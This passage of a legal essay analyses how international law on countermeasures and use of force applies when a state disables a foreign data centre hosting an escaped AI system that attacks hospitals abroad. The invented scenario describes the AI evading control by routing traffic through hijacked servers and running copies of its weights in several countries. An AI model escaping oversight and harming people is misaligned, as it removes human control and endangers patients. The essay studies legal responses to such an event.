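International law does not require a government to have a particular kind of evidence before it acts, or to publish the evidence it has. Dias cites the national positions of Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom on this point. In 2015 a UN expert group stressed that states should substantiate their accusations, as Stroppa notes, but this was only a recommendation.

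The Tallinn Manual recognises that a state can seldom attribute a cyber operation with complete certainty. It suggests weighing how reliable, plentiful, direct and specific the information is, and whether it comes from technical data or human sources. This advice is useful to a government before it acts, but an attribution that follows it can still be wrong.

Secrecy hurts the acting state if the dispute reaches a tribunal, because the state then has to prove its excuse. In 2008 Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States in a case brought by an American company, Corn Products International. The tribunal called an earlier breach "an absolute precondition" for countermeasures. But the United States was not a party to the case, so the tribunal had no power to decide whether it had broken the law, and Mexico's defence failed. A state can therefore be right about the earlier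 breach but unable to prove it in the court that hears the claim.

A countermeasure can also destroy the evidence that would justify it. Portugal held an inquiry soon after the shooting at Naulilaa and concluded that Sereno had done his duty, but the file was lost when the fort burned after the German attack. By the time the arbitrators heard witnesses in the 1920s, the four main participants were dead. An operation against a data centre could erase the logs that record what the AI system did and when the operator told the government. A careful state would copy the evidence before interfering with the machines.

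Finland pointed out in its 2020 national position that a state may be able to attribute a hostile operation "only afterward", while countermeasures should normally take place during the wrongful act. Dias replies that a state must still establish attribution first, online as elsewhere. The drawback of this strict rule is that some victims will be unable to take countermeasures while an attack is under way.

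Two points reduce the disadvantage of waiting. First, a state may take countermeasures to obtain reparation after the breach has ended, so it does not lose the right by delaying. Second, Dias suggests that a series of closely linked operations by the same state may form one continuing breach, which would allow the victim to investigate the early attacks and respond before the later ones. Finland's difficulty is also smaller when the claim rests on due diligence, because the victim need not show that the host state carried out the attack. But it must show what the host government knew, and technical data alone will rarely reveal that.

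Some governments may want defensive software to make these judgements faster than people can. Stroppa argues that such software can trace a computer by its network address but cannot decide whether a state is legally responsible. Her doubts about the technology predate the AI agents of 2026 and may become outdated. Even if the software improves, a state that delegates the decision to it is still legally responsible for any mistake.

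### How a state could be wrong about an AI system

Four mistakes seem especially likely:

- The state identifies the wrong location. An AI system may route its traffic through rented or hijacked servers, so the last visible address could be in a country that has nothing to do with the attack. Chen and colleagues discuss a hijacked server of this kind and agree that the victim may act against the country where it stands only if that country has committed a breach of its own.
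- The state mistakes a copy for the original. Anyone who has the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, can run the same system in several countries. The country that hosts an idle copy has not let its territory be used for an attack, and shutting that copy down will not help the hospitals.
- The state wrongly believes that the government knew. The operator may have known for weeks without telling anyone, or a warning may have sat unread in an inbox, as OpenAI's email to Australia did.
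- The state takes a human attack for an AI system's. The host must act against serious harm from its territory in either case, so the error may not matter if the location is right. But a host that receives a demand to stop an escaped AI system may honestly reply that it has found none, and its failure to look for a human attacker is then harder to call unreasonable. If the attacker was an official, the host's breach is the attack itself.

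These doubts accumulate. In the invented example, suppose that the injured state is 90% sure that the system is running in the data centre. If it is there, the injured state is 80% sure that the government knew. If the government knew, it is 75% sure that the government could have stopped the system. The chance that all three hold is:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54, or 54%

Each estimate is fairly high, but together they leave a 46% chance that the host has committed no breach. This is the sum of a 10% chance that the location is wrong, an 18% chance that the location is right but the government did not know, and an 18% chance that the government knew but could not have acted. To be 90% sure that the location is right and that the government knew and could have acted, the injured state would need to be about 97% sure of each.

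Officials could easily miss this if separate teams report each finding as "likely". The law sets no percentage at which a state may act, but 54% would be a weak basis even under a reasonable-belief standard. Officials can also use the figure to see where more work would help most. A clear demand to the host, which the law requires anyway, might raise the probability that the host knew from 80% to 99%, and the overall estimate to about 67%. Most of the remaining doubt would be about whether the host was able to stop the system.

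### What the acting state owes if it was wrong

If the host state was innocent, the state that disabled the data centre cannot defend the operation as a countermeasure. If the operation breached an obligation, as the French and African Union view of sovereignty implies, the acting state is responsible for that breach. It must end the operation, restore the machines as far as it can and compensate the host for the remaining loss. It cannot deduct the $40 million of damage to its own hospitals, because the host does not owe that money. The hospitals may have a claim against the company.

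The mistaken state could also owe compensation for damage beyond the data centre. In the Naulilaa award, the arbitrators generally limited compensation to direct damage but added part of the indirect damage that Germany should have expected. A state that cuts off a data centre with 300 other customers should expect them to suffer losses too.

Acting in good faith does not reduce the compensation a state owes under the Articles. But Article 39 takes account of a victim's wilful or negligent contribution to its injury, so a host that carelessly sent the injured state false information about the system's location might recover less.

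The mistaken state might also plead necessity, which does not require an earlier breach by the host state but has strict conditions. This plea could help if the acting state was wrong only about what the host government knew, but it would hardly help if it had disabled the wrong data centre.

The host may also take countermeasures, subject to the same conditions. Chen and colleagues point out that any other state whose rights the operation violated may independently do the same, in proportion to its own injury. Two governments may then each believe that the other broke the law first. Only one can be right, but neither has to accept anyone else's ruling on the question unless both have accepted a court's jurisdiction.

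Even when a tribunal settles the matter, it may take years. Portugal waited until 1928 for a decision on Germany's 1914 attacks, and until June 1930 for an award on reparations. According to the United Nations' *Execution of German-Portuguese Arbitral Award of June 30th, 1930* (1933), arbitrators were still dealing in February 1933 with the conflict between that award and the Young Plan, the general settlement of Germany's war reparations.

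## May a countermeasure stop the harm itself, or only press the host state to act?

Suppose the host government knew that an AI system on its territory was attacking hospitals abroad, could have stopped it and did nothing. Article 49(1) of the ILC Articles allows the injured state to take countermeasures only "in order to induce" the host to comply with its obligations. Freezing the host's assets until it switches the system off plainly fits those words. It is harder to classify the injured state switching the system off remotely, because the harm stops without the host having done anything.

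Besides ending the breach and repairing the damage, the host state may have to promise not to repeat it. In its commentary, reproduced in *Countermeasures*, the Commission treats the first two as the main goals of countermeasures. It considers countermeasures highly unlikely to be justified against a state that has stopped the breach and offered compensation but refuses to apologise, and it takes a similar view of promises. An injured state may care more about a promise that nobody will restart the AI system than about the money, but the host's refusal to give one would be a weak basis for countermeasures on its own.

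A tribunal will also examine a measure's actual purpose. In 2007, arbitrators heard a claim by two sweetener companies, Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, against the Mexican tax at issue in the Corn Products case. Mexico again called the tax a countermeasure. The arbitrators concluded from the facts that Mexico had not enacted it to induce the United States to comply with the North American Free Trade Agreement. A government that disables a data centre belonging to its own industry's main competitor should expect similar scrutiny, especially if it has left an equally harmful system alone elsewhere.

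### Two readings of "induce"

On the narrow reading, a countermeasure imposes consequences for the breach so that the host government decides to comply. An injured state that turns off the machines itself bypasses that decision and does what the host was obliged to do.

The ordinary meaning of "induce" supports the narrow reading, since to induce people to do something is to get them to do it. So does the Commission's explanation that a state should give notice of countermeasures so that the target has a chance to "reconsider its position". In 2005 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on the same Mexican tax, interpreted a clause on measures "to secure compliance" with laws. It took "secure" to mean "enforce", and observed that the ILC Articles "do not speak of enforcement" but of inducing a state to comply. The ruling is useful but not strong authority for the narrow reading, because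 the panel was deciding whether a trade agreement covered action against other states or only domestic law enforcement, and did not have to consider whether a countermeasure may stop a breach directly.

Dias defends the broad reading. She argues that "induce" can include "obtain" or "secure" without stretching the language, and that several governments used such words when they commented on the Articles. The Commission's commentary describes countermeasures as a way "to procure cessation and reparation". She adds that direct action is sometimes the only way to get a state to comply, and that countermeasures are coercive anyway, so it matters little whether the coercion is direct or indirect.

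The point about coercion is the least convincing. Coercing a government means making it choose something, and shutting down its machines does not do that. Dias is more persuasive when she argues that the two kinds of action are hard to separate. A state that blocks foreign assets may want to pressure their owner or to stop the owner from using them to commit the wrong, and the act looks the same in both cases.

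The same problem arises when a state withholds money it owes the responsible state, which Dias counts as direct action. If the injured state owed the host $40 million under a loan agreement and held the money back, it would press the host to pay for the damage to the hospitals, but it would also already have the money. The debate about Russian state assets is partly about this distinction. A freeze presses Russia to pay for the damage in Ukraine, while confiscation would let others spend the money on repairs at once. Dias does not rule out confiscation, but she warns that it could easily become punishment. Even on her broad reading, then, a state must still show that its direct action serves compliance.

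The ICJ neither approved nor ruled out direct action in the Danube case. Czechoslovakia had diverted the river on its own territory so that it could run a power station without Hungary's help, which was an almost pure example of direct action. The Court found the diversion disproportionate and said it therefore did not need to rule on the further condition that a countermeasure must aim to induce compliance.

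On balance the broad reading seems better, because the narrow one would allow a state to freeze billions of dollars to get a server switched off but not to switch it off itself, even if that did far less harm to the host.

### The missing "interim measures of protection"

The Commission's 1996 draft required an injured state to negotiate before taking countermeasures, but allowed it to take "interim measures of protection" in the meantime to preserve its rights. The Commission dropped that phrase from the final Articles, where Article 52(2) allows "urgent countermeasures" for the same purpose.

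Dias sees this as support for the broad reading. She says that the Commission's reports treated direct and indirect countermeasures as equivalent in nature, and that some states wanted the separate category removed for this reason. An act that protects the injured state's rights would then be a countermeasure even if it puts no pressure on anyone.

That inference is fair, but the old category was mainly about timing. It covered urgent measures a state took before giving notice or offering to negotiate, whether they worked directly or indirectly. Freezing a bank account before the owner can empty it would have qualified, and is a typical way to apply pressure. The commentary on the new rule also mentions temporary freezes and stay orders, which keep things as they are while the dispute continues. Neither involves one state doing what another should have done.

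The change also means that a state that wants to act quickly cannot disable a foreign server and avoid the law of countermeasures by calling the operation protection. The operation must serve the purpose in Article 49, however urgent it is.

### What governments have assumed

Few governments have addressed the question directly, but some seem to assume that a countermeasure may stop the harm itself. In a 2019 letter to parliament, the Dutch government said that a countermeasure could be, for example, an operation to shut down networks that another state is using for a cyberattack. Australia's 2020 position, collected by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, defines countermeasures as measures "taken to secure cessation of, or reparation for" an unlawful act.

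The Dutch example carries more weight because it describes shutting machines down, whereas Australia's choice of verb in a general definition may not reflect a considered view. But the Dutch government had in mind a state that is itself carrying out the attack, so stopping the machines stops the breach. If a private company's system has escaped and the host state has merely failed to deal with it, the machines cause the harm, but the breach is the state's failure to act.

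Japan's 2022 National Security Strategy, which Dias cites, proposed that the government should be able to penetrate and neutralise attackers' servers, in advance where possible. This shows that governments want the option of direct action, but the strategy states policy and does not claim that every such operation would be a countermeasure. An operation carried out before any breach could not be a countermeasure.

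Legal experts also discuss direct action as a normal option. ITPro's *Counting the consequences of cyber attacks* quotes Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual 2.0, saying it is "great" if a victim can shut the attacking system down. If the victim cannot get in, he suggests that it "impose a bit of pain" until the other side gives up. He treats pressure as the fallback, whereas under the narrow reading it is the only lawful method.

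CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a worked example for government lawyers, extends the idea to gathering evidence. After several days of attacks on its banks and businesses, State A remotely searches computers in State B to find out who is responsible. State B has a record of refusing legal cooperation and might destroy the evidence. According to the scenario's legal analysis, the search can qualify as a countermeasure if State B is in fact responsible for the attacks.

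This is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading, because a secret search puts no pressure on State B. It does not fit easily with the broad reading either, because a search does not stop an attack, so State A would have to argue that the search was a step towards stopping it. A state that searches a foreign data centre for an escaped AI system would have a better argument if it was ready to disable the system once found.

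### When is a countermeasure necessary?

The United States and Denmark have said that countermeasures must be necessary as well as proportionate, and the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Norway also seem to list necessity as a separate requirement. Dias finds it unclear what these states mean by necessity. During the drafting of the Articles, some governments, including Argentina and Thailand, wanted to allow countermeasures only if milder means, such as dispute settlement, were unavailable.

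Dias finds no separate condition of necessity in the Articles. She derives it mainly from the purpose of countermeasures, so a countermeasure is necessary only if it can help bring about cessation or reparation. A measure that comes too late to stop the breach and cannot induce the host to repair the damage has no lawful purpose. She also links necessity to the duty to settle disputes peacefully, so a countermeasure that endangered international peace might not meet the condition even if it could bring about cessation or reparation.

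The International Law Commission (2001) used similar reasoning in an earlier version of the commentary, circulated that July, to explain why a state should not be limited to answering a breach in kind. If the breach concerns human rights, a matching response would be "most unlikely to have any instrumental effect" on the responsible state. In the final version, the Commission simply calls such responses inconceivable, but the earlier wording shows that it was asking whether a measure could work.

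A state can hardly need certainty that a countermeasure will make the host act, because any government may hold out against pressure. Suppose the escaped system is running in ten of the host's data centres and the injured state can reach only one. Disabling that one will not end the attack, so it is hard to defend as a way of stopping the harm itself. It might still persuade the host to deal with the other nine, which would make it an ordinary measure of pressure.

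As a condition for countermeasures, necessity concerns whether a state may take them at all, while proportionality limits how much harm they may do. The plea of necessity is separate and does not depend on a prior breach.

### Refusal, failure and loss of control

These rules are easiest to apply to a host that could stop the system but refuses. In a similar case, CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a victim state asks the country where an attack originated to investigate and immediately shut down the servers involved. Several days later, the victim announces that it has received no answer. If the silent government knew of the attack and could have acted, it has very likely breached its duty of due diligence. The victim may then disable the servers itself on the broad reading, but may only press the government to do so on the narrow one.

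The injured state could try to satisfy both readings with a single measure by taking the data centre's machines offline and telling the host government that they can run again once the government has isolated the AI system. This would stop the attack on the hospitals at once and give the host a strong reason to act, since 300 other customers would want their service back. The harm to those customers would still have to be proportionate. A secret shutdown could not satisfy both readings, because a government that does not know who shut down the machines, or why, cannot respond to the pressure. It would therefore depend on the broad reading.

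If the host is using all reasonable means to stop the system but failing, a countermeasure would pressure a government that is already doing what the law requires. If the host has refused a reasonable step, such as cutting power to the data centre, the injured state can press it to take that step or, on the broad reading, achieve the same result remotely.

The answer is less clear if the host starts too late. Suppose it ignores the attack until day 5, then does everything it reasonably can, but the system has spread and the attack continues. The breach was the failure to act, so it ended when the host began doing what it could, even though the harm continues. The injured state may still use countermeasures to obtain compensation for damage caused by the delay, but it cannot justify disabling the system as a way to end the breach.

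The injured state might argue instead that disabling the system is a form of reparation. A responsible state must, where possible, restore the situation that existed before its breach, and if the host had acted on day 1, the system would no longer be running. On the broad reading, the injured state could then restore that situation itself. This argument is plausible, but the injured state would have to show that prompt action would have worked. If the system would have escaped control anyway, the host's delay did not cause the continuing harm.

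Finally, the host may have lost all means of control, perhaps because rebels hold the region where the data centre stands. Pressure cannot induce a government to do what it is unable to do. The broad reading does not help much either, because it lets an injured state secure only what the host owes, and due diligence does not require the impossible. Disabling the system might therefore not qualify as a countermeasure, even if it saved the hospitals. If the host lost control through its own earlier breach, it may owe compensation, and the injured state can press for that.

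If the injured state offers to disable the system and the host refuses, the injured state could argue that accepting help was the one reasonable step the host had left, so refusing it was a breach. It could then press the host to consent or, on the broad reading that a countermeasure may stop the harm itself, disable the system without consent. The argument seems untested, and it is uncomfortable for any state that values control over its own territory. A host could also reasonably refuse one state's help if it had already asked a state it trusted more to disable the system.

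## When does disabling a data centre become a use of force?

Countermeasures may not involve force, even if they are allowed to stop the harm directly. Under Article 50(1)(a) of the ILC Articles, countermeasures "shall not affect" the duty in the UN Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force. That duty, set out in Article 2(4) of the Charter, covers force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, and force that is inconsistent with the UN's purposes in any other way. A state that bombs a data centre therefore cannot justify the strike as a countermeasure, however serious the host's breach and however few people the strike hurts. It would have to rely on self-defence, the host's consent or a Security Council decision.

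The ban on forcible countermeasures is older than the Articles. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared, without a vote, that states have a duty not to carry out reprisals involving force. The arbitrators in the 1978 Air Services case, whom Dias quotes, allowed countermeasures only within the general rules on armed force. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) and *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025), from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), both repeat the ban.

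The Corfu Channel case involved something close to a forcible countermeasure. In November 1946, three weeks after mines in the channel damaged its ships, Britain sent warships to sweep the channel in Albanian waters against Albania's wishes. It argued that it could intervene to secure the mines as evidence, and that the sweep was self-protection or self-help. The ICJ rejected both arguments and called the supposed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force". It held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had breached its own obligations first. The Court did not say whether the sweep also breached Article 2(4), so the judgment is of little help in deciding what counts as force.

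Threatening force is unlawful too. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ advised that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be. Finland's position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, is that a threatened cyberattack could breach the Charter if the threat is sufficiently precise and directed against another state. An injured state may therefore threaten to take the host's data centre offline if doing so would stay below the level of force, but it may not threaten to bomb the building. A government that adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as its policy, and named the foreign projects it was ready to destroy, might already be making an unlawful threat.

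### Scale and effects

The Charter does not define force. Its drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal to include economic pressure, so freezing a state's assets is not force even if it does great damage. Governments judge cyber operations more by their effects than by the tools used. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found that every state that had addressed the question judged an operation by its consequences.

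Many of these states use a test called "scale and effects". The ICJ introduced it in 1986, in the case about the contras, to separate an armed attack, which permits self-defence, from lesser violence such as a border incident. The Tallinn Manual then applied it to the lower threshold of a use of force. Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be a use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam report that no state has objected to applying the test this way. The African Union's members explain that scale includes the duration of an attack, the weapons used and the nature and location of the targets, and that effects means the extent of the damage.

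The comparison is easy if code makes two trains collide. It is much harder if code leaves every machine intact but useless, because conventional weapons rarely do that. The Tallinn experts did not think that an operation had to break something to be force. They pointed out that the ICJ had treated arming and training the contras as a use of force by the United States, although those acts did no physical damage themselves. To help with such cases, the experts listed eight factors that they expected governments to weigh:

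- Severity is the harm to people, property and important national interests.
- Immediacy is how soon the consequences appear, and so how much time the two governments have to settle the matter peacefully.
- Directness is how closely the operation is connected to the harm.
- Invasiveness is how far the operation reaches into systems that the target state wants to protect.
- Measurability is how easily the target state can identify and count the effects.
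- Military character is the operation's connection with armed forces or military action.
- State involvement is how closely a government is tied to the operation.
- Presumptive legality is whether international law generally permits that kind of act, as it does espionage, propaganda and much economic pressure.

Suppose a military cyber unit takes the data centre in the invented example offline for two hours. The operation would be immediate, direct, invasive and military, a government would have carried it out, and the loss of service would be measurable. Most governments would still not call it a use of force, because the harm would be so slight. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, severity is the only factor that can decide the question on its own, and a highly invasive operation that causes only a temporary loss of service is unlikely to qualify as a use of force.

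The list has a weakness for judging countermeasures. A government's direct attack on a foreign server will usually score high on several of the other factors, so those factors do little to distinguish one such operation from another. All the factors are also predictions about how states will react, and the Dutch government has said that they are not binding legal criteria. Denmark endorses all eight as useful reference points but admits that few other states have done so. Governments tend to choose some of the factors and add their own. France, for example, considers the origin of the operation and its intended effects.

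### When nothing breaks

Governments agree that a cyber operation can be a use of force if it kills people or does substantial physical damage. They disagree about operations that only stop a system from working or cause economic loss.

The United States has the narrowest test among the large cyber powers. Its Defense Department said in 2020 that its lawyers ask whether an operation causes physical injury or damage that would count as force if caused by a missile or a mine. Israel also relies on expected physical damage, injury or death, though it says there may be room to examine other operations as practice develops.

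Norway goes furthest in accepting that a cyber operation can be a use of force without physical damage. Its 2021 position is that digital sabotage of a power grid or telecommunications network could be a use of force if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state, and that sabotage of the banking system may be one too. Ireland said in 2023 that significant impairment of critical infrastructure may qualify without physical damage. France also does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force, and mentions penetrating French military systems to weaken the country's defences. The Netherlands and Denmark say they cannot rule out that an operation causing very serious economic damage would be a use of force.

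Italy says it is controversial to treat a mere loss of function as a use of force, but accepts that reliance on computers could justify doing so. Finland says that whether the collapse of a financial system could be an armed attack "merits further consideration". Brazil wants governments to settle these unclear cases together.

The EU's member states tried to set out some common ground in the 2024 declaration approved by the Council of the European Union. They recognise that a cyber operation can severely disrupt daily life without damaging anything, and they say that several operations together might be comparable to a conventional use of force. They keep the comparison with conventional force as the test and do not say that severe disruption is enough by itself.

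New Zealand's 2025 statement includes significant damage to "state functioning" among the effects that may make an operation a use of force. It also lists deliberately causing a loss of functionality in a healthcare, financial or electricity network as an example of prohibited intervention, which suggests that such a loss need not reach the level of force. The revision had concentrated on other subjects (MFAT, *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law*, 2025). Later that year, New Zealand told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it still wanted to use the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security to discuss when cyber activity becomes a use of force (MFAT, *2025 UNGA First Committee Thematic Cluster statement*, 2025).

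The broader view is gaining support, at least in NATO. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* describes a 2026 survey in which Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu compared the positions of 27 of the alliance's 32 members. They found that many allies would weigh severe non-physical consequences, including economic harm.

That support is still cautious, because states that say "may" or "cannot be ruled out" have not committed to a rule. When New Zealand issued its first statement in 2020, most states that had addressed the subject gave no examples of non-destructive operations that would count as force, according to Just Security's *New Zealand Pushes the Dialogue on International Cyber Law Forward*. Norway has since given several, but no state has tested them in a real dispute. Brazil observed in 2021 that no state was generally understood to have claimed that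 a cyberattack violated the ban on force.

On present evidence, loss of function alone is probably not enough to make disabling a data centre a use of force in most cases, though a very severe loss might be. A broad definition of force also restricts the state that adopts it. Norway's gives it an argument against anyone who sabotages its banks, but Norway could not easily sabotage another country's banks and call that a non-forcible countermeasure.

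### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard example of code causing physical damage. It made centrifuges fail at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of them. Most experts attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

The first Tallinn Manual (2013) reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. In the Lieber Institute summary, Corn and Jensen acknowledge that many people call it a use of force, but note that no state has done so. Iran complained about the sabotage but did not formally claim that it was a use of force.

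Iran may have stayed silent because it did not want to admit how much damage it suffered, or to face calls at home for a military response, so its silence does not prove that it thought the operation lawful. But states make customary law, and here the clearest view of what the law requires comes from academics. A court could probably easily classify the deliberate destruction of 1,000 machines as force, because the effect is so similar to that of a bomb. It would have less guidance on an operation that did a tenth of the damage.

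Stuxnet also shows why it matters whether an operation counts as force. The Security Council had required Iran to suspend enrichment from 2006, and Iran had continued. A state defending the sabotage as a countermeasure could have cited that breach and argued that it was trying to make Iran comply. But countermeasures may not involve force, so if the operation was a use of force, the argument fails even if the state met every other condition.

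### From a lost connection to a missile strike

An injured state could disable the data centre in the invented example in several ways, some of which would clearly not be a use of force.

The easiest case is cutting a data centre's network connection for a few hours, which falls well below force on the American, French and Norwegian tests. It may still breach sovereignty. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* summarises Thailand's 2025 position that a cyber operation below the level of force is still an internationally wrongful act. The outage could be excused if it qualified as a countermeasure.

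The main positions differ on whether a loss of computing service lasting several weeks is a use of force. The United States would probably say it is not, because every machine still works once the operation ends. Norway and Ireland would consider who else uses the data centre. If the other customers are advertising agencies and game studios, an outage is expensive but the country can still function. If the national health service and the largest banks depend on the same machines, Norway and Ireland could both call the operation force. The Netherlands and Denmark would look at the damage to the economy as a whole, which might be minor in a large country but severe in a small one.

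Permanent data loss is worse for customers, but it is not much more comparable to the effects of a bomb. Under the American approach, deleting files is not physical damage, though it can cause physical damage. Australia's test includes indirect consequences that a state could reasonably expect, so an operation that erased prescriptions and led to patients' deaths could be force. France would consider the target and the intended effects. If the only lasting loss is the developer's model weights, few governments would be likely to call it force, even if the weights were very expensive to produce. Whether a countermeasure may cause permanent damage at all is a separate question.

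Burning out the hardware is much closer to Stuxnet. If each of the data centre's 20,000 chips cost $30,000, replacing them would cost $600 million, and a government that destroyed them with a bomb would plainly have used force. Under the American comparison, destroying them with code would also be force, and Norway says that destroying objects could clearly be force. States still disagree about how much damage is required. Poland gives "permanent and significant damage" to a power plant as an example, while Iran refers to damage that is widespread and grave. One ruined cooling pump would not meet either description. Foreseeable damage also counts, so burnt-out chips would count even if the state meant only to stop the computing, provided it could foresee that they would overheat.

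Disabling a data centre by cutting power to the surrounding town harms people who have nothing to do with it. The legal analysis in CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, about a cyber operation against a power grid, includes foreseeable deaths, for example in hospitals that lose electricity. If people die or equipment is destroyed, the United States and Norway would both probably call the operation a use of force. If power returns without serious harm having occurred, Norway still might, but the United States probably would not. Some of the Tallinn experts would go further and treat severe harm to critical infrastructure as an armed attack even if nothing is destroyed. Disconnecting only the data centre's own supply would be closer to a loss of service, if the machines survive.

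A missile strike on a data centre is a use of force under every published approach, even if the building is empty. Most governments would also readily call the destruction of a large data centre an armed attack.

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, starting fires and cutting off power. Buzatu (2026) reports in *Bombing Clouds* that the outages spread to banking, payments, food delivery, transport and logistics.

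Iran's strikes on the data centres took place during an armed conflict in which US forces were attacking targets in Iran. They were not countermeasures, and the law on countermeasures could not have excused them. Buzatu says that a data centre supporting military operations might be a military objective under the law of armed conflict, but that the public record does not show whether the ones Iran hit were supporting such operations.

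The service failures are more useful than the fires as evidence of where the threshold of force lies. If a cyber operation had caused the same outages but left the buildings intact, Norway might have called it a use of force. Under the American test, the answer would have depended on whether the operation led to injuries or property damage. A government that disables a large commercial data centre after March 2026 will also find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the wider disruption.

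The US Defense Department warned in 2020 that a target state may disagree when American lawyers conclude that an operation is not a use of force. Most states that have addressed the issue treat an armed attack as the gravest form of force, but the United States claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. If a foreign government burned out the chips in an American data centre, Washington could therefore consider itself entitled to respond with necessary and proportionate force, even if that government did not classify its own operation as a use of force.

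### Could limited force ever be a countermeasure?

A minority of lawyers think the ban on forcible countermeasures has an exception. On the majority view, a state that suffers a small use of force may not defend itself with force, because it has not suffered an armed attack. The minority argues that if countermeasures must also be peaceful, an aggressor can keep using a little force at a time while its victim may respond only with sanctions and similar measures.

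Judge Bruno Simma addressed this gap in his separate opinion in the Oil Platforms case of 2003. He thought a state facing hostile military action below the level of an armed attack could respond with defensive measures, including limited military ones. He set strict limits of necessity, proportionality and timing, and he did not think other states could join in. He still agreed that the American attacks on the Iranian platforms were unlawful.

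Simma relied on an ambiguity in the 1986 judgment about the contras. The ICJ had said that force below the level of an armed attack could justify "proportionate counter-measures" by the victim, but not forcible countermeasures by another state on the victim's behalf. It did not say whether the victim's own measures could be forcible, and Simma thought they could.

Corn and Jensen made a similar case for cyberspace in a 2018 article, arguing that a state facing an unlawful use of force below the level of an armed attack should be able to respond with limited cyber force. This is appealing because a brief operation that damages the attacker's machines might end the violence with less harm than months of economic pressure. A minority of the Tallinn Manual 2.0's experts also accepted forcible countermeasures against force that is not an armed attack.

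Most authorities reject the exception. Article 50 does not contain one, and the General Assembly's 1970 declaration does not distinguish between large and small reprisals. Barring forcible replies to minor uses of force also serves to prevent escalation. Without that bar, two states that disagreed about who used force first could both claim to be acting lawfully while the violence grew. Simma's limits reduce this risk, but each state would have to apply them to itself in the middle of a confrontation.

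In 2007, arbitrators in a maritime boundary dispute between Guyana and Suriname held that countermeasures may not involve force. In June 2000, Surinamese navy boats had approached an oil rig working in the disputed waters under a Guyanese licence and ordered it to leave within twelve hours or face the consequences. The rig left, and nobody fired a shot. Suriname argued that its actions were law enforcement or, failing that, lawful countermeasures against illegal drilling. The arbitrators found that Suriname had threatened force, so they did not need to decide whether Guyana had broken the law first.

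The award strongly supports the general rule but is weaker authority against Simma. Guyana had allowed a company to drill, which is not a use of force, so the arbitrators did not face the situation he described, and they dealt with the point briefly. Even so, they stated the rule without an exception, and no international court has adopted the exception he proposed.

The Belgian lawyer Olivier Corten argues that very minor acts of coercion, such as some police operations abroad, are too small to be "force" under Article 2(4). Such acts may still violate sovereignty, but they could then be excused as countermeasures. Tom Ruys, also a Belgian lawyer, replied in 2014 that state practice does not support a general exclusion for minimal force, and he was concerned that one would weaken the ban on force. CCDCOE notes the argument for a minimum level of gravity, but governments have not agreed on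 one.

The Guyana and Suriname award gives some support to each side. The arbitrators accepted that a state may use force to enforce the law at sea if it is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary, so not every forcible act breaches the Charter. But they held that the navy's order was closer to a threat of military action than to law enforcement, although it did no damage. For a data centre, the dispute matters most if an operation ruins only one or two components. Corten's view leaves more room for treating such an operation as a possible countermeasure, while on Ruys's view the small amount of damage would not by itself take it outside the ban on force.

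The arguments for limited forcible countermeasures offer little help to the injured state in the invented example. The host government neglected to stop a private company's system, but it did not use force against the hospitals. Simma, Corn and Jensen all assume a victim responding to force. Their arguments might apply if the host's own intelligence service had run the system and caused damage that amounted to force but fell short of an armed attack. Even then, the injured state has no cyber force of its own, and Simma's exception would not allow a third state to use force on its behalf.

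## Must the effects be reversible, and may model weights or hardware be destroyed?

Deleting an AI system's model weights damages no hardware, so few governments would call it a use of force. But if nobody has kept a copy, the loss is permanent, and a countermeasure should only suspend an obligation temporarily. Article 49(3) of the ILC Articles requires states to take countermeasures, "as far as possible", in a way that will "permit the resumption of performance of the obligations in question".

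This requirement is separate from the rule that countermeasures must be temporary. *Countermeasures* includes a 2009 decision on American cotton subsidies, in which a World Trade Organization arbitrator took the Commission's term to mean "temporary measures". A freeze on a bank account meets both requirements, because the state that imposed it can lift it and the money is still there. Deleting a file is temporary in the sense that the act takes only seconds, but its effects may be permanent.

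### The obligation or the machines?

Article 49(3) refers to the acting state's own obligation. The Commission took the idea from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must not prevent it from coming back into force. An injured state that remotely shuts down the data centre suspends its duty to respect the host's sovereignty, but it could resume that duty the next day even if it had destroyed every chip in the building. On this reading, the rule hardly restricts a single destructive operation.

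The host could reply by describing the obligation more narrowly, as a duty to leave those particular machines alone, which nobody can perform once the machines are destroyed. The Article gives no guidance on how narrowly to describe an obligation, so the result may depend on which description is used.

The alternative is to ask whether the measure's effects can be undone, which the Commission's commentary also supports. The Commission writes that countermeasures should restore lawful relations and should not create situations "which cannot be rectified" whatever the responsible state does. It also warns that inflicting "irreparable damage" could amount to punishment. Dias treats reversibility mainly as a question about effects, as do Chen and colleagues, whose Chinese and European members agree on this point. However, Chen and colleagues explain the words "as far as possible" in terms of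 the acting state's obligations.

Taken literally, however, the effects reading would rule out most countermeasures. Crawford pointed out in 2000, during the drafting, that a state can unfreeze assets or let another country's airlines fly again but cannot undo the losses suffered in the meantime, when an airline close to insolvency might have collapsed. Nobody had suggested that a state must compensate everyone for such losses, and Crawford thought that this duty would make many countermeasures impossible.

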